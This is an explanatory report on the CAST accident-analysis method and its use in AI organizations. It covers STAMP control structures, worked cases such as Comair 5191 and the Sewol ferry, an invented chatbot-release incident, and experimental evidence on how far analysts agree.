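# CAST accident analysis in AI organizations: analyst disagreement, effort and barriers to use

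## What a CAST analysis involves and where analysts must choose

Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) is a method for explaining accidents and incidents. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it, and most of its early trials dealt with aviation. An analyst using CAST models who controlled what, then works out why that control was inadequate. Software companies, including AI developers, usually write a post-mortem instead, which sets out the timeline of an incident, names one or more causes and lists repairs. A few have tried Leveson's methods, including Google, on its Maps service. Others considering CAST will want to know whether two analysts would reach the same findings about the same incident, and how much time and skill the work takes. Both depend on what the analyst has to produce and how much of it the method leaves to judgement.

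### Safety as a control problem

CAST is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Leveson set out at length in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). In STAMP, accidents come from inadequate control over how a system behaves, and they can happen even when every part works. Older safety methods treat an accident as a chain of events with a broken part or a human mistake near the start.

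The basic unit is a control loop, in which a controller (a person, team, organization or piece of software) acts to keep a process within limits. The controller's instructions and interventions are called control actions, and the information it receives about the state of the process is called feedback. Its beliefs about the process make up its process model (for a human, a mental model). Controllers act on these beliefs, so late, wrong or missing feedback can lead a careful and competent person to do something dangerous. Several loops arranged by level of authority form a control structure.

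*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) illustrates the idea with the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after a maintenance stop and warmed it with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst pellets inside and gave off gas. An automatic protection system then closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out, as its designers intended. This also trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded. No protective device had failed before the explosion. Both operators and designers believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated them.

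Engineers use a related method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), to look for hazards before an accident happens. Leveson and John Thomas describe its four steps in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). First, analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are the system states that could lead to those losses. Second, they draw the control structure. Third, for each control action, they ask when it would be dangerous for the controller to omit it, give it, mistime it, stop it too soon or continue it too long. Fourth, they write scenarios that explain how a controller might come to do so. STPA analysts look for every scenario that could occur, rather than explaining the one that did, as they would in CAST. Much of the research on how analysts differ concerns STPA. Both methods need a control structure, so difficulty in drawing one probably affects CAST too, but results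 about lists of unsafe control actions are less applicable to CAST.

### The five steps

*Engineering a Safer World* describes CAST in nine steps. Leveson's later CAST handbook groups the work into five parts. Joel Parker Henderson summarises these parts in *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, and a reliability engineer writing for the software company Red Hat has adapted them to service outages. Analysts can move back and forth between the parts as they learn more.

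The crash of Comair flight 5191 at Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006 is a good case for following the steps. The pilots took off in the dark from runway 26 instead of runway 22, and runway 26 was too short for their aircraft. Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot, analysed the crash with CAST in a master's thesis, and Leveson's MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, go through his findings.

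An analyst first identifies the system and its boundary, the loss, the hazard, and the safety constraint, which restates the hazard as a rule. For Comair, the hazard was aircraft operating on the wrong runway, and the constraint was that the control structure must prevent this. The analyst then writes a timeline without conclusions or blame and lists the questions it raises, such as why nobody had told the crew about construction work at the airport. CAST analysts leave the explanation until later, whereas a post-mortem's timeline often already contains one because its writers have chosen which event to call the root cause. The analyst also uses the constraint to judge every party, including those who don't appear in the timeline.

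The analyst next draws the control structure as people designed it to work. Controllers go in boxes, with arrows pointing down for control actions and up for feedback. Nelson's diagram has the flight crew near the bottom and, around and above them, the airline, the control tower, the airport authority, the chart publisher Jeppesen, the national centre for flight data and several offices of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He marked the feedback lines that were missing. For instance, the airport authority had not set up a way to hear about safety problems from the pilots who used the airport. A control structure shows such a gap as a downward arrow with no arrow coming back. A timeline would not show a report that nobody sent, because it lists only things that happened.

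In the third step, the analyst works through the controllers from the bottom up and records four things for each: its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions (including omissions), the flaws in its process model, and the context of its decisions. In Nelson's analysis, the crew believed they were on runway 22. They trusted an airport chart that no longer matched the taxiways, and they expected a dark runway because they had heard that lights were out in many places. The tower controller cleared them for takeoff while they waited at the wrong runway. He was tired and was doing the tower and radar jobs alone. Above him, the tower's management had asked for more staff without success. Above them, the FAA office responsible for staffing had given its guidance on separate tower and radar controllers only verbally and had not checked whether anyone followed it.

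The National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the crew's failure to use the available cues and to cross-check their runway. It listed two contributing factors, the crew's off-topic conversation and an FAA failing over clearances for crossing runways. CAST adds findings like Nelson's, which traced the causes from the cockpit up to a staffing policy. But Nelson analyzed the crash after the board had investigated it, and we can't tell from one analyst's extra findings whether a second analyst would have reached them.

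Recording beliefs also guards against hindsight bias. Leveson discusses an official report on a chemical tank overflow, which concluded that the control room operator had enough evidence to know the tank was filling. She points out that he had closed the valve, his panel showed it closed, and the flow meter read zero. A lower alarm that should have sounded first was broken, which he did not know, and the alarm that did sound had been giving false warnings about once a month. The investigators recommended reinforcing the operators' duty to respond to alarms, whereas Leveson's reading suggests adding a sensor that detects the valve's true position.

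In the fourth step, the analyst looks for causes that don't belong to any single box. Henderson's summary lists the places to look: communication and coordination, the organization's system for storing safety information, the design of its safety management, culture, economic pressure, and change over time. The Comair findings contain a clear example. The airport authority relied on official notices to tell pilots that the charts were out of date. The flight data centre distributed local notices only narrowly. Comair had received the relevant notice by fax but left it off the crew's papers because it expected the tower's recorded broadcast to include it, and the tower had not put every local notice on the broadcast. Each party had some reason to assume the crew would be informed, and an analyst who treated the four omissions as separate errors would recommend four reminders and miss that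 shared assumption.

Last, the analyst writes an improvement program that lists changes to the control structure, names a person responsible for each, and includes feedback to check whether the changes worked. Post-mortems also produce action items, but these tend to address whatever broke. A CAST analyst may end up with too many recommendations. Leveson lists more than thirty for a fictional accident at a chemical plant called Citichem, which she uses to teach the method. She writes that "there is no algorithm" for choosing among them, because political and situational factors are always involved.

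Post-mortems still have value. The Red Hat article acknowledges that most organizations have already moved away from hunting for a single root cause and look for all the contributing causes they can think of, but it criticizes them for doing so ad hoc. Compared with a good post-mortem, CAST mainly adds a set of prompts about where to look.

### What the steps leave to the analyst

Leveson objects to event chains because the result depends on who draws them. In 1995 an American Airlines flight crashed near Cali, Colombia, after the pilot asked for clearance to approach by a beacon named Rozo and then typed "R" into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon and turned the aircraft toward the mountains. Nobody disputes that the pilot made the request and typed the letter, but *Engineering a Safer World* lists seven plausible explanations of how one led to the other, from the pilot's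 haste to the absence of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. A CAST analyst is supposed to include all seven. But someone still decides what goes on the diagram, so the result can still depend on who does the analysis, and researchers have therefore run experiments on how far analysts agree.

The analyst first decides where to draw the system boundary. The *STPA Handbook* calls a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst" and advises drawing the boundary around whatever the designers have some control over. In the Citichem example, Leveson includes the neighbouring town's public health, so the explanation covers the city councillors who approved a children's park beside the plant fence. An analyst who drew the boundary at the fence would study the same explosion with most of the same facts, but would leave out the decision about the park.

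Deciding who counts as a controller is harder than it sounds. In the handbook's sense, control means making purposeful decisions to achieve a goal, generally with authority over whoever carries them out. Provoking a response is not enough: a pilot who declares an emergency forces air traffic control to react, but the declaration counts as feedback. To keep the diagram manageable, the MIT OpenCourseWare slides say to start from the physical process and add a controller only when it is needed to explain an inadequacy already found. This rule is sensible, but it makes every addition depend on what the analyst has so far judged inadequate. The handbook tells beginners that mistakes about who controls whom seldom matter much, because a control action mislabelled as feedback will turn up again when the analyst reaches feedback problems. That later step would not catch a party missing from the diagram,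 because the party has no arrows to check.

The analyst must also choose a level of abstraction, or how much to put in one box. The handbook suggests starting with a single "flight crew" and splitting it into individual pilots later if necessary. An STPA glossary from the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, places the lower level where attention shifts from the whole system's role in its surroundings to what a component does. Large boxes save time but hide what passes between the people inside them. When two aircraft collided near Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, the assistant to the controller on duty had held back ideas that might have helped because he felt it was not his place to offer them. An analyst who drew one box for the whole control room would have no line between the two on which to record this.

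The handbook's method for identifying feedback links is close to a derivation. The analyst takes a responsibility, asks what the controller must believe to carry it out, and asks what information would keep that belief accurate. For example, an aircraft's brake computer has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it must detect skids, which requires wheel speeds. Feedback is harder to identify in organizations, where the analyst must decide whether a dashboard that nobody opens or a remark in a corridor counts. Leveson borrows a distinction from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker between data that existed somewhere and data that people could realistically notice given everything else they were doing. Two analysts could accept this distinction and still disagree about which data people could have noticed.

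CAST does not specify when to stop asking why. Leveson criticises investigators who stop at a familiar or politically acceptable cause, or when they run out of information. CAST analysts face the same temptations higher up the control structure. Leveson's Citichem analysis goes as far as the town's government and residents, but she says a full analysis would continue to the state and federal levels. The Moerdijk analysis stops at the decision to give operators no automated help during startup, because the official report gives no reason for it. Leveson thinks industry standards can help by giving analysts a less arbitrary measure of which controls should have existed.

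### An invented example: three days of bad advice

In this invented case, a company releases a chatbot update that has passed every test. For three days, the chatbot tells some users who ask about painkillers that they can safely exceed the dose on the packet. Users complain through a report button. On the third day, a journalist calls the press office, and the company restores the old version.

Analyst A records the loss as "the chatbot gave harmful advice" and draws four boxes: the model, the evaluation team, the engineers and the users. Working upward, A finds that the engineers released the update because the evaluation team reported a pass. The team had tested the model with single questions about doses and believed that a pass on these also covered long conversations, but the harmful answers came late in long conversations. A recommends a test with long conversations. The finding is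 correct and useful, and A has blamed nobody.

Analyst B records the loss as "three days of harmful advice". The missing test explains how the harm began but not why it lasted three days, so B looks for who could have ended it sooner. B adds to the diagram a release committee, which approves updates and can withdraw them, and product management, which receives the complaints. To withdraw the update, the committee would have had to know that users were reporting harm. Product management was counting those reports for a monthly summary of customer satisfaction but had no channel for passing them to the committee. The committee's members had seen the update pass its tests and had heard nothing since, so they reasonably believed that all was well. B recommends A's test, and also that reports of harm reach the committee within hours.

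A would not have reached B's conclusion by studying the same four boxes more carefully. A might well notice that the engineers heard nothing from users, but A's diagram leaves out the people who approved the release, so it cannot show a missing line to them. Both analysts followed the rule of adding controllers only when an inadequacy calls for them. Their analyses diverged over a few words in the first step, before either had drawn anything. If the next bad update fails in a way that no test anticipates, A's recommendation will not catch it, but B's might. B's analysis required interviews in two more departments, and B also stopped at some point, without asking who had decided that the committee should look at updates only before their release.

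## Controlled experiments on whether analysts agree

In the chatbot example, the two analysts diverged before either had started a diagram. Most controlled studies of agreement give analysts a finished diagram, so that everyone answers the same question. The most detailed test of CAST does this too. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2024) asked 30 safety practitioners in Queensland, Australia, to analyse one fatal crash with three methods and to repeat the analyses four weeks later. They found only three earlier studies of how stable or accurate such methods are.

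Besides CAST, the participants used AcciMap and AcciNet. An AcciMap analyst arranges contributing factors in levels, with regulators and government near the top and physical events at the bottom, and draws lines to show which factors influenced which. An AcciNet analyst attaches factors to a network of the tasks that people and machines were carrying out.

### One crash, three methods, two occasions

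Hulme and colleagues based their experiment on a crash in Arizona on 18 March 2018, when an automated Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed a pedestrian. They chose this case because the public record was detailed and the failures lay at several levels of the system. The crash is also more like an AI incident than the cases used in most trials of CAST.

The 30 participants attended a one-day workshop in October 2020 and an identical one in November. At the first, they heard an introduction to systems thinking. For each of the three methods in turn, they received some training, practised for 30 minutes in small groups on the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, and checked their work against the official investigation. Each person then spent an hour alone analysing the Uber crash with that method, under exam conditions. Across both workshops, this came to 180 hours of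 individual analysis.

For the CAST hour, the researchers handed out a finished control structure with 14 control and feedback mechanisms (the arrows between the boxes) and a list of 17 contributory factors. They had also filled in the controllers and mechanisms on the spreadsheet. Participants only had to decide which mechanism each factor belonged to (the placing task) and choose a type of control or feedback failure for it from a standard list (the classifying task).

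Placing a factor takes judgment. In an invented example, the factor is "the safety driver was looking away from the road". One analyst might put it on the arrow from the driver to the car, because the driver failed to brake. Another might put it on the arrow from the company to the driver, because nobody was supervising her attention. Both placements are reasonable, but they suggest different repairs.

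The researchers measured intra-rater reliability by comparing each of the 30 participants' analyses with the same person's analysis from a month earlier. To measure inter-rater reliability, they picked 10 participants with several years of applied safety experience and compared each one's November analysis with those of the other nine. Comparing all 30 with one another would have taken far more work.

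### How to score agreement

Hulme and colleagues borrowed their scoring from signal detection theory, which treats one analysis as a prediction of another. A hit (H) is a choice that appears in both. A false alarm (FA) appears only in the analysis doing the predicting, and a miss (M) only in the analysis it is meant to predict. A correct rejection (CR) is an option that both analysts left alone. Three statistics follow from these counts:

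- Hit rate = H / (H + M)
- False alarm rate = FA / (FA + CR)
- Matthews correlation coefficient = (H×CR − FA×M) / √((H+FA)(H+M)(CR+FA)(CR+M))

The hit rate is the share of the second analyst's choices that the first analyst also made. The false alarm rate is the share of the options the second analyst did not choose that the first analyst did. The Matthews coefficient uses all four counts and ranges from −1 for completely opposite analyses to 1 for identical ones, with 0 meaning no relationship. Hulme and colleagues considered a hit rate above 0.80 and a false alarm rate below 0.20 acceptable. They described coefficients of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as weak, moderate and strong.

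Suppose two analysts both assign each of the 17 factors to one of 14 mechanisms, so there are 17 × 14 = 238 possible placements. They agree on 10 placements, so H = 10. Each analyst also makes 7 placements that the other does not, so FA = 7 and M = 7. That leaves CR = 238 − 24 = 214. The hit rate is 10/17, or 0.59, and the false alarm rate is 7/221, or 0.03. The coefficient is (10×214 − 7×7) / √(17×17×221×221) = 2,091/3,757, or 0.56.

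A low false alarm rate in this experiment is not evidence that the analysts agreed. In the illustration, the rate looks excellent even though the analysts disagreed about 7 of the 17 factors. Each factor has one chosen mechanism and 13 unchosen ones, so there are many correct rejections however much the analysts disagree. If they had agreed on nothing, the false alarm rate would still have been only 17/221, or 0.08, well inside the acceptable range. Hulme and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that future studies rule out implausible options before counting. Their reported median for placing factors in CAST was 0.05, a little higher than the illustration would give at a similar hit rate, so perhaps some participants put a factor in more than one place.

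The coefficient is a better measure. When both analysts make the same number of choices, it equals the hit rate minus the false alarm rate (0.59 − 0.03), so total disagreement would make it slightly negative. In this case it also equals Cohen's kappa, a more common measure of agreement beyond chance, if chance means picking one of the 14 mechanisms at random. Results reported as kappa are therefore roughly comparable with these.

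### What the CAST analysts agreed on

The median hit rate between analysts was 0.61 for placing factors and 0.56 for classifying them. A typical pair put about ten of the 17 factors in the same place. If disagreements over place and type were unrelated, the pair would agree on both for only about six. The median coefficient across the two tasks was 0.49, just under what the researchers call moderate. Only 16% of comparisons reached the 0.80 threshold for placing, and 3% for classifying.

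Those percentages come from 90 comparisons, but ten people make only 45 pairs. Hulme and colleagues counted each pair twice, once with each analyst as the predictor. The coefficient is the same both times, because swapping false alarms and misses doesn't change it. Each person also appears in nine of the pairs. The significance tests treated the 90 comparisons as separate data points, so their very small p-values make the results look more certain than they are. The double counting doesn't affect the medians, but they still describe only ten people.

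Participants were not very consistent with themselves either. The mean hit rate between their October and November answers was 0.66 for placing and 0.43 for classifying, with a mean coefficient of 0.47. The gap between the most and least consistent participants on placing was 0.88, so if each factor had one place, the least consistent participant put at most two of the 17 factors where they had put them a month before.

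The within-person and between-person figures come from different groups, which may explain why people agreed with others about as well as with themselves, and better than with themselves on classifying. The within-person figures cover all 30 participants and compare a first attempt with one made after a second day of training, so anyone whose answers changed because they had learned something in between counted as inconsistent. The between-person figures cover ten experienced practitioners, all on their second attempt, who probably agreed more than the full group would have in October. A company whose engineers have just attended their first workshop should expect less agreement.

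The poor result for classifying factors may matter less in practice, because an analyst who follows Leveson's handbook can describe each controller without choosing a label from a list. Hulme and colleagues repeat an older criticism that the list comes from engineering and fits social systems poorly, and they recommend a new list. Disagreement about where to place a factor is harder to dismiss, because the placement helps determine whose control the company tries to improve.

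### Why CAST came out ahead

CAST did better than the other two methods between analysts but not within them.

| | CAST | AcciMap | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing factors, between analysts (median hit rate) | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Classifying or linking factors, between analysts (median hit rate) | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Both tasks, between analysts (median coefficient) | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
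| Placing factors, same analyst (mean hit rate) | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Classifying or linking factors, same analyst (mean hit rate) | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Both tasks, same analyst (mean coefficient) | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The researchers had no obvious reason to favour CAST. All five had helped to create AcciNet, and three had worked on *Models and methods for collision analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2019). That earlier study compared eight methods on the same Uber crash, using theoretical and practical criteria, and recommended AcciMap for road collision investigations in the UK. CAST's lead over AcciMap is consistent with Filho, Jun and Waterson's comparison of published analyses of the Sewol ferry disaster, in which causal factors overlapped by 65% for CAST and 38% for AcciMap.

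Even so, the lead over AcciMap comes almost entirely from one task, in which AcciMap participants drew lines between factors. The methods scored similarly on placing factors, at 0.61 and 0.57. But when AcciMap participants drew lines between their 37 factors, which make 666 possible pairs, the median hit rate between analysts was 0.27. Most participants could not reproduce their own lines a month later.

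This was the only task in the experiment that required participants to draw connections themselves. The CAST participants were given a control structure, which Hulme and colleagues suggest may help explain why CAST scored best. If so, CAST did better partly because its users had less to decide. The weak AcciMap result may then be the study's closest evidence of how much analysts disagree when they draw their own diagrams. The comparison is loose, because an AcciMap line can represent almost any influence, whereas an arrow in a control structure must represent a control action or feedback. That stricter definition should make agreement easier.

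Hulme and colleagues also describe a smaller test by Igene, Johnson and Long (2022), who had three teams draw AcciMaps in a healthcare setting. The teams drew 15, 31 and 21 links, and were more consistent about factors close to the physical work than about organizational ones. This last finding is a concern for CAST users even though it comes from another method, because organizational causes are the main thing CAST is meant to add to a post-mortem.

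The order of the methods may also have affected the results. Participants apparently used AcciMap first, then CAST, then AcciNet. By the time they reached CAST they had spent an hour on the crash, and by AcciNet they may have been tired. Varying the order would have separated these effects from those of the methods.

Hulme and colleagues advise practitioners, particularly those who work alone or in small teams, to consider CAST. The advice is reasonable for choosing among the three methods, but CAST's overall median hit rate between analysts was 0.57, far below the 0.80 that the researchers had set as acceptable, and someone working alone has no colleague to catch a misplaced factor.

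### How expert the experts were

Hulme and colleagues' abstract refers to "30 expert analysts", but only two of the participants rated their expertise in CAST as medium or high before the training, compared with eight for AcciMap and none for AcciNet. Most also knew little about road safety, and the researchers call the level of expertise low in their discussion of limitations. The participants were well qualified in other respects. Twenty-four had a postgraduate qualification, 20 rated their expertise in systems thinking as medium or high before the training, and 18 did so for accident causation and analysis.

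So the results apply to safety professionals who had recently learned CAST, after about six hours of training spread over three methods. They are useful to a technology company, whose first CAST analysts would also be new to the method and might know less about accident investigation. Years of experience with CAST could well raise agreement, but could also leave analysts with settled habits of their own, and the study had too few experienced users to test this. Hulme and colleagues propose repeating the study with highly trained analysts and a full day of training on each method.

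The results exclude 13 of the 43 people who attended the first workshop. Seven withdrew before the second, and six more had missing or incomplete data. If people who struggled were more likely to drop out or leave a spreadsheet unfinished, the remaining 30 would look more consistent than the original group.

### What the finished control structure left out

The researchers had already made most of the choices that CAST leaves to the analyst, from the system boundary to the feedback links, so the experiment did not test whether two analysts would draw the same control structure. The researchers had also read the accident report and picked out the factors. Hulme and colleagues say that agreement would have been lower if participants had built their own control structures, or had investigated the crash as well as analysing it.

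Nobody knows how much lower the hit rate would be. Suppose that only 70% of the arrows on one analyst's diagram have a counterpart on the other's (an invented figure, which could be too high or too low), and that the factors are spread evenly among the arrows. A factor on an unmatched arrow can't produce a hit, so if the analysts agreed as well as before on the rest, the hit rate for placing would fall from 0.61 to about 0.43. Separate lists of factors would lower it further, because a factor that only one analyst had noticed could not match.

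In the chatbot example, this design would have hidden the whole disagreement. If both analysts had received B's diagram and a list of factors that mentioned the complaints the release committee never saw, A would probably have placed those complaints on the right arrow. The two might then have scored well above 0.80, even though A would never have found that factor alone.

The same difficulty affects STPA. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) deals with software that changes its own behaviour while it runs. The paper notes that analysts' perspectives shape the control structure, which in turn strongly affects the results. It offers a reference control structure for such software, with steps for adapting it to a particular system. The researchers often went back to the source material to check details when they followed the steps themselves.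 They think the approach makes an analysis more repeatable, but they did not have several analysts try it independently. A company could keep a standard control structure for its own releases. Its analysts would then start from the same diagram, but they would also share any gap in it.

The experiment also stopped well before the end of a CAST analysis. Participants did not write down what each controller believed, look for causes that cut across controllers or recommend changes. Two analysts could put a factor on different arrows and still propose the same repair, or place and classify all 17 factors the same way and disagree about what to do. A company mostly wants to know whether its analysts would recommend the same changes, and hit rates for placing and classifying factors give only indirect evidence of that.

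As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment, either in its original form or with analysts drawing their own control structures.

### Narrower questions produce more agreement

Two recent studies that did not use CAST show how much agreement is possible when the task is tightly defined. In *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis* (2026), two accident specialists read reports from four collections and classified each statement of fact by its role in the accident. They agreed on 89% to 94% of the statements, with a kappa between 0.83 and 0.91. However, the researchers had already divided the reports into statements and settled the definitions and decision rules, so the specialists did not have to decide what counted as a separate fact.

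The other study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), covers 156 incidents in services that run trained models for users. Engineers sorted each incident into one of four root-cause categories: infrastructure, model configuration, inference engine (the software that runs the model) or operations. Two engineers first tried draft rules on about a fifth of the incidents, discussed where they had differed and rewrote the rules. The team later labelled 31 incidents a second time, and about 90% of the labels matched the originals, with a kappa of 0.89. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.75 to 1.00.

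Compared with CAST's 0.49, these figures suggest that much of the disagreement among CAST analysts is avoidable. A rulebook with worked examples, revised after a trial run, might well improve agreement on the classifying task, and perhaps on placing too. But the engineers were also answering a much narrower question. Analysts A and B could have put the chatbot's bad advice in the same one of four categories and still disagreed about whether anyone needed to change how complaints reach the release committee. Four categories may be enough for a company counting which kinds of fault are most common, but they are of little help to one that wants to know why a known problem went uncorrected for three days.

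### Agreement with an expert's answer

Analysts can agree with each other and all be wrong, so researchers also test validity by comparing participants' work with an expert analysis. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021) tested the validity of CAST, AcciMap and AcciNet, using the same procedures they later used to test reliability. Safety practitioners learned and applied all three methods, and the researchers scored their answers against the expert analysis for hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. Each method achieved a weak to moderate positive correlation, below the 0.80 the researchers wanted, and they judged the results unsatisfactory.

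The three methods performed about equally well on this test, so analysts using CAST agreed more with each other but not noticeably more with the expert. One possible reason is that a supplied diagram and a short list of failure types lead people to similar answers without bringing those answers closer to the expert's. The expert analysis may also be part of the problem. It required the same judgements, and a participant who departs from it may have noticed something the expert missed.

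The same group ran a similar study of STPA. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022), participants assessed risks on two occasions with STPA or one of two other systems-based methods, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. The researchers compared each participant's two attempts and also checked the results against an expert reference. STPA users identified the most risks, but stability and accuracy were again weak to moderate, with no significant difference between methods. In the CAST experiment, the researchers used "weak to moderate" for coefficients between 0.31 and 0.49. The STPA study is only indirect evidence about agreement because it did not compare analysts with one another. Still, analysts who can't reproduce their own list of risks are unlikely to produce the same list as another analyst.

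STPA looks stronger in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023), which tested four methods on a hypothetical workplace with hazardous manual work. STPA had the highest hit rate and the highest Matthews coefficient against a benchmark analysis. But each method had only one analyst, and individuals varied widely in the CAST experiment, so the result could reflect the analyst as much as the method. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA with two older methods, fault trees and failure mode analysis, using 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. It measured how much the students found and how long they took, but not whether they found the same things.

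Combining several analyses is one possible remedy for unreliable individual analysts. Hulme and colleagues are wary of this because pooling unreliable analyses adds false alarms as well as hits. However, *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation*, a validity study of Net-HARMS, reports that individual participants did poorly against an expert analysis, but that validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled each group's results.

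Both can be right, depending on how the team combines its work. Keeping every factor that anyone proposes will catch more real causes but also more spurious ones. Keeping only those that several people propose will remove many of the spurious ones, but it would have discarded Analyst B's finding about the complaints if only B had made it. A team can avoid this by investigating any factor that only one person lists. For B's finding, that would mean asking product management what it did with the reports. Hulme and colleagues suggest that future experiments compare teams with individuals, and they expect groups to produce more stable results.

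## Independent analyses of the same accident

In the controlled CAST experiment, every participant started from the same finished diagram. Published analyses of a single accident are a less controlled but more realistic test, because each analyst had to draw a control structure from scratch. The best-documented case is the South Korean ferry Sewol, which capsized on 16 April 2014 on its way from Incheon to Jeju Island. Of the 476 people aboard, 304 died, most of them high school students. The ferry was carrying too much cargo, badly tied down, and less than half the ballast water it needed to stay stable. It heeled over in a sharp turn, the cargo slid to one side, and the ferry did not right itself.

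### How much the Sewol analyses overlapped

*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared the procedures, level of detail, causal factors and recommendations of two STAMP studies and two AcciMap studies of the same disaster. The causal factors overlapped by 65% between the STAMP studies, by 38% between the AcciMap studies, and by as little as 8% across methods.

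Anyone counting overlap has to decide when two differently worded factors are the same. If one analyst wrote "the captain overlooked the overloading" and another wrote "the crew did not enforce the cargo limit", a strict reader would not match them. An earlier version of the comparison, *Four studies, two methods and one accident* (2017), gave 61% for STAMP and 31% for AcciMap, apparently for the same four studies. The ranking was the same in both versions, but shifts of four and seven points suggest that the percentages are only approximate.

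The choice of formula matters more. In *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us about accident causation?*, their review of studies published up to July 2018, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues list two AcciMap analyses of the Sewol, one with 29 factors and one with 28. Filho and colleagues probably compared these two. If 38% is the share of one analyst's list that also appears on the other's, about 11 factors matched. If it is the share of all distinct factors across the two lists that appear on both, about 16 did. Filho and colleagues' abstract defines reliability only as the "degree of overlap", which fits either reading.

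The analysts also worked from different documents. According to the review, one AcciMap team used the report of South Korea's audit board and the other used the report of its maritime safety tribunal, and both used media coverage. The STAMP analysts probably both used the tribunal's report, so some of STAMP's 27-point lead may be due to the documents. One pair of studies per method is also too few to separate the effect of the method from that of the analysts, since two STAMP analysts who think alike could agree just as closely without a reliable method.

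A low overlap between methods does not mean that either was wrong, although Filho and colleagues treat overlap as a measure of validity. A STAMP analyst records unsafe control actions and mistaken beliefs, while an AcciMap analyst records events, decisions and conditions, so they could describe the same facts in entries that nobody would match. The shared headings may also raise STAMP's own 65%, since two people filling in the same form tend to write similar things.

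The 65% happens to be close to the median hit rate of 0.61 for placing factors in the controlled experiment. The Sewol figure is more encouraging, because the analysts had to find their own factors as well as place them, but it is also much less certain.

### Two control structures for one ferry

None of these percentages measures whether the analysts drew the same boxes and arrows. Checking that requires the STAMP studies themselves, which are probably Kim, Nazir and Øvergård (2016), *A STAMP-Based Causal Analysis of the Korean Sewol Ferry Accident*, and a master's thesis by Kwon (2016), *System Theoretic Safety Analysis of the Sewol-Ho Ferry Accident in South Korea*. The thesis is dated February 2016 and the article March 2016, so neither is likely to have drawn on the other. Leveson supervised the thesis, and Kwon and Leveson (2017) published part of it as a conference paper with the same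 title.

| | Kim and colleagues | Kwon |
|---|---|---|
| Official sources | Reports by the tribunal and the fisheries ministry | Reports by the tribunal and the audit board, plus trial documents |
| What the analysis explains | Decisions that led to the high death toll | The capsizing and the failed rescue, as two separate processes |
| Scope of the control structure | Shows development and operation, but the analysis covers only operation | Runs from the national government down to the helmsman, cargo and passengers |
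| Form of the findings | 52 control flaws under five headings | Responsibilities, context, unsafe decisions and mistaken beliefs for each controller |
| Feedback | 2 of the 52 flaws | Six feedback loops to improve, for the capsizing alone (2017 paper) |

The analyses differ most visibly on feedback. In their review, Hulme and colleagues sort Kim and colleagues' 52 flaws into 25 inadequately enforced safety constraints, 11 badly executed control actions, 9 problems of context, 5 mistaken beliefs and only 2 cases of poor or missing feedback. Kwon and Leveson recommend repairing six feedback loops, including those between the crew and the company's managers and between the company's logistics team and the firms that loaded and tied down the cargo.

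Some of this gap is probably due to labelling, since flaws and recommendations are different units and an analyst could record an unsent report as an unenforced constraint. Labelling may also explain the difference over coordination. Kwon and Leveson trace most of the bad decisions to coordination. Kim and colleagues did not use it as a heading, but in their article's highlights they give unsafe interactions among components a "vital role", which sounds like much the same finding.

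Kwon's thesis and the later 2017 paper show the effect of a system boundary more clearly than any comparison with Kim and colleagues, because the analyst and the overall diagram stay the same, though the two works are not independent of each other. The thesis has two hazards, the ferry capsizing and rescuers failing to save everyone aboard. The 2017 paper keeps only the capsizing. Its boundary includes the crew, the ferry's owner, the loading and lashing companies, and the Korea Shipping Association, an industry body whose officers checked ferries before departure.

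In the 2017 paper, the coast guard approves the ferry's operations manual, and the recommendations to it are about checking that manual properly. In the thesis, it is also responsible for rescuing the passengers. Kwon reports the audit board's finding that the regional coast guard headquarters never told the rescue units that passengers were staying in their cabins, so the helicopter crews rescued only people on the decks. Kwon and Leveson state that they left the rescue out of the 2017 paper's scope, so it makes no recommendation about this failure.

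The boundary analysts draw on the diagram is also a poor guide to whom they examine. Kwon and Leveson list 15 roles in eight groups, including an inspector at the Korea Register of Shipping, a coast guard officer and the fisheries minister, all of whom are outside the boundary they drew. Two analysts could therefore agree on the boundary but disagree about how far to look beyond it, or examine the same people despite drawing different boundaries.

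The ballast water shows why it matters to include the right controller in an analysis. The shipping association's officer had only one numerical check, the load line, a mark on the hull showing how low a ship may sit. A crew can load extra cargo and still meet the line by carrying less ballast, which leaves the ship top-heavy. The Register of Shipping had required at least 1,703 tons of ballast when it approved the ferry's modifications, but the ferry sailed with 761. The officer did not properly understand the requirement because the register and the association communicated badly. Kwon and Leveson recommend that the register send its limits directly to the association and the coast guard.

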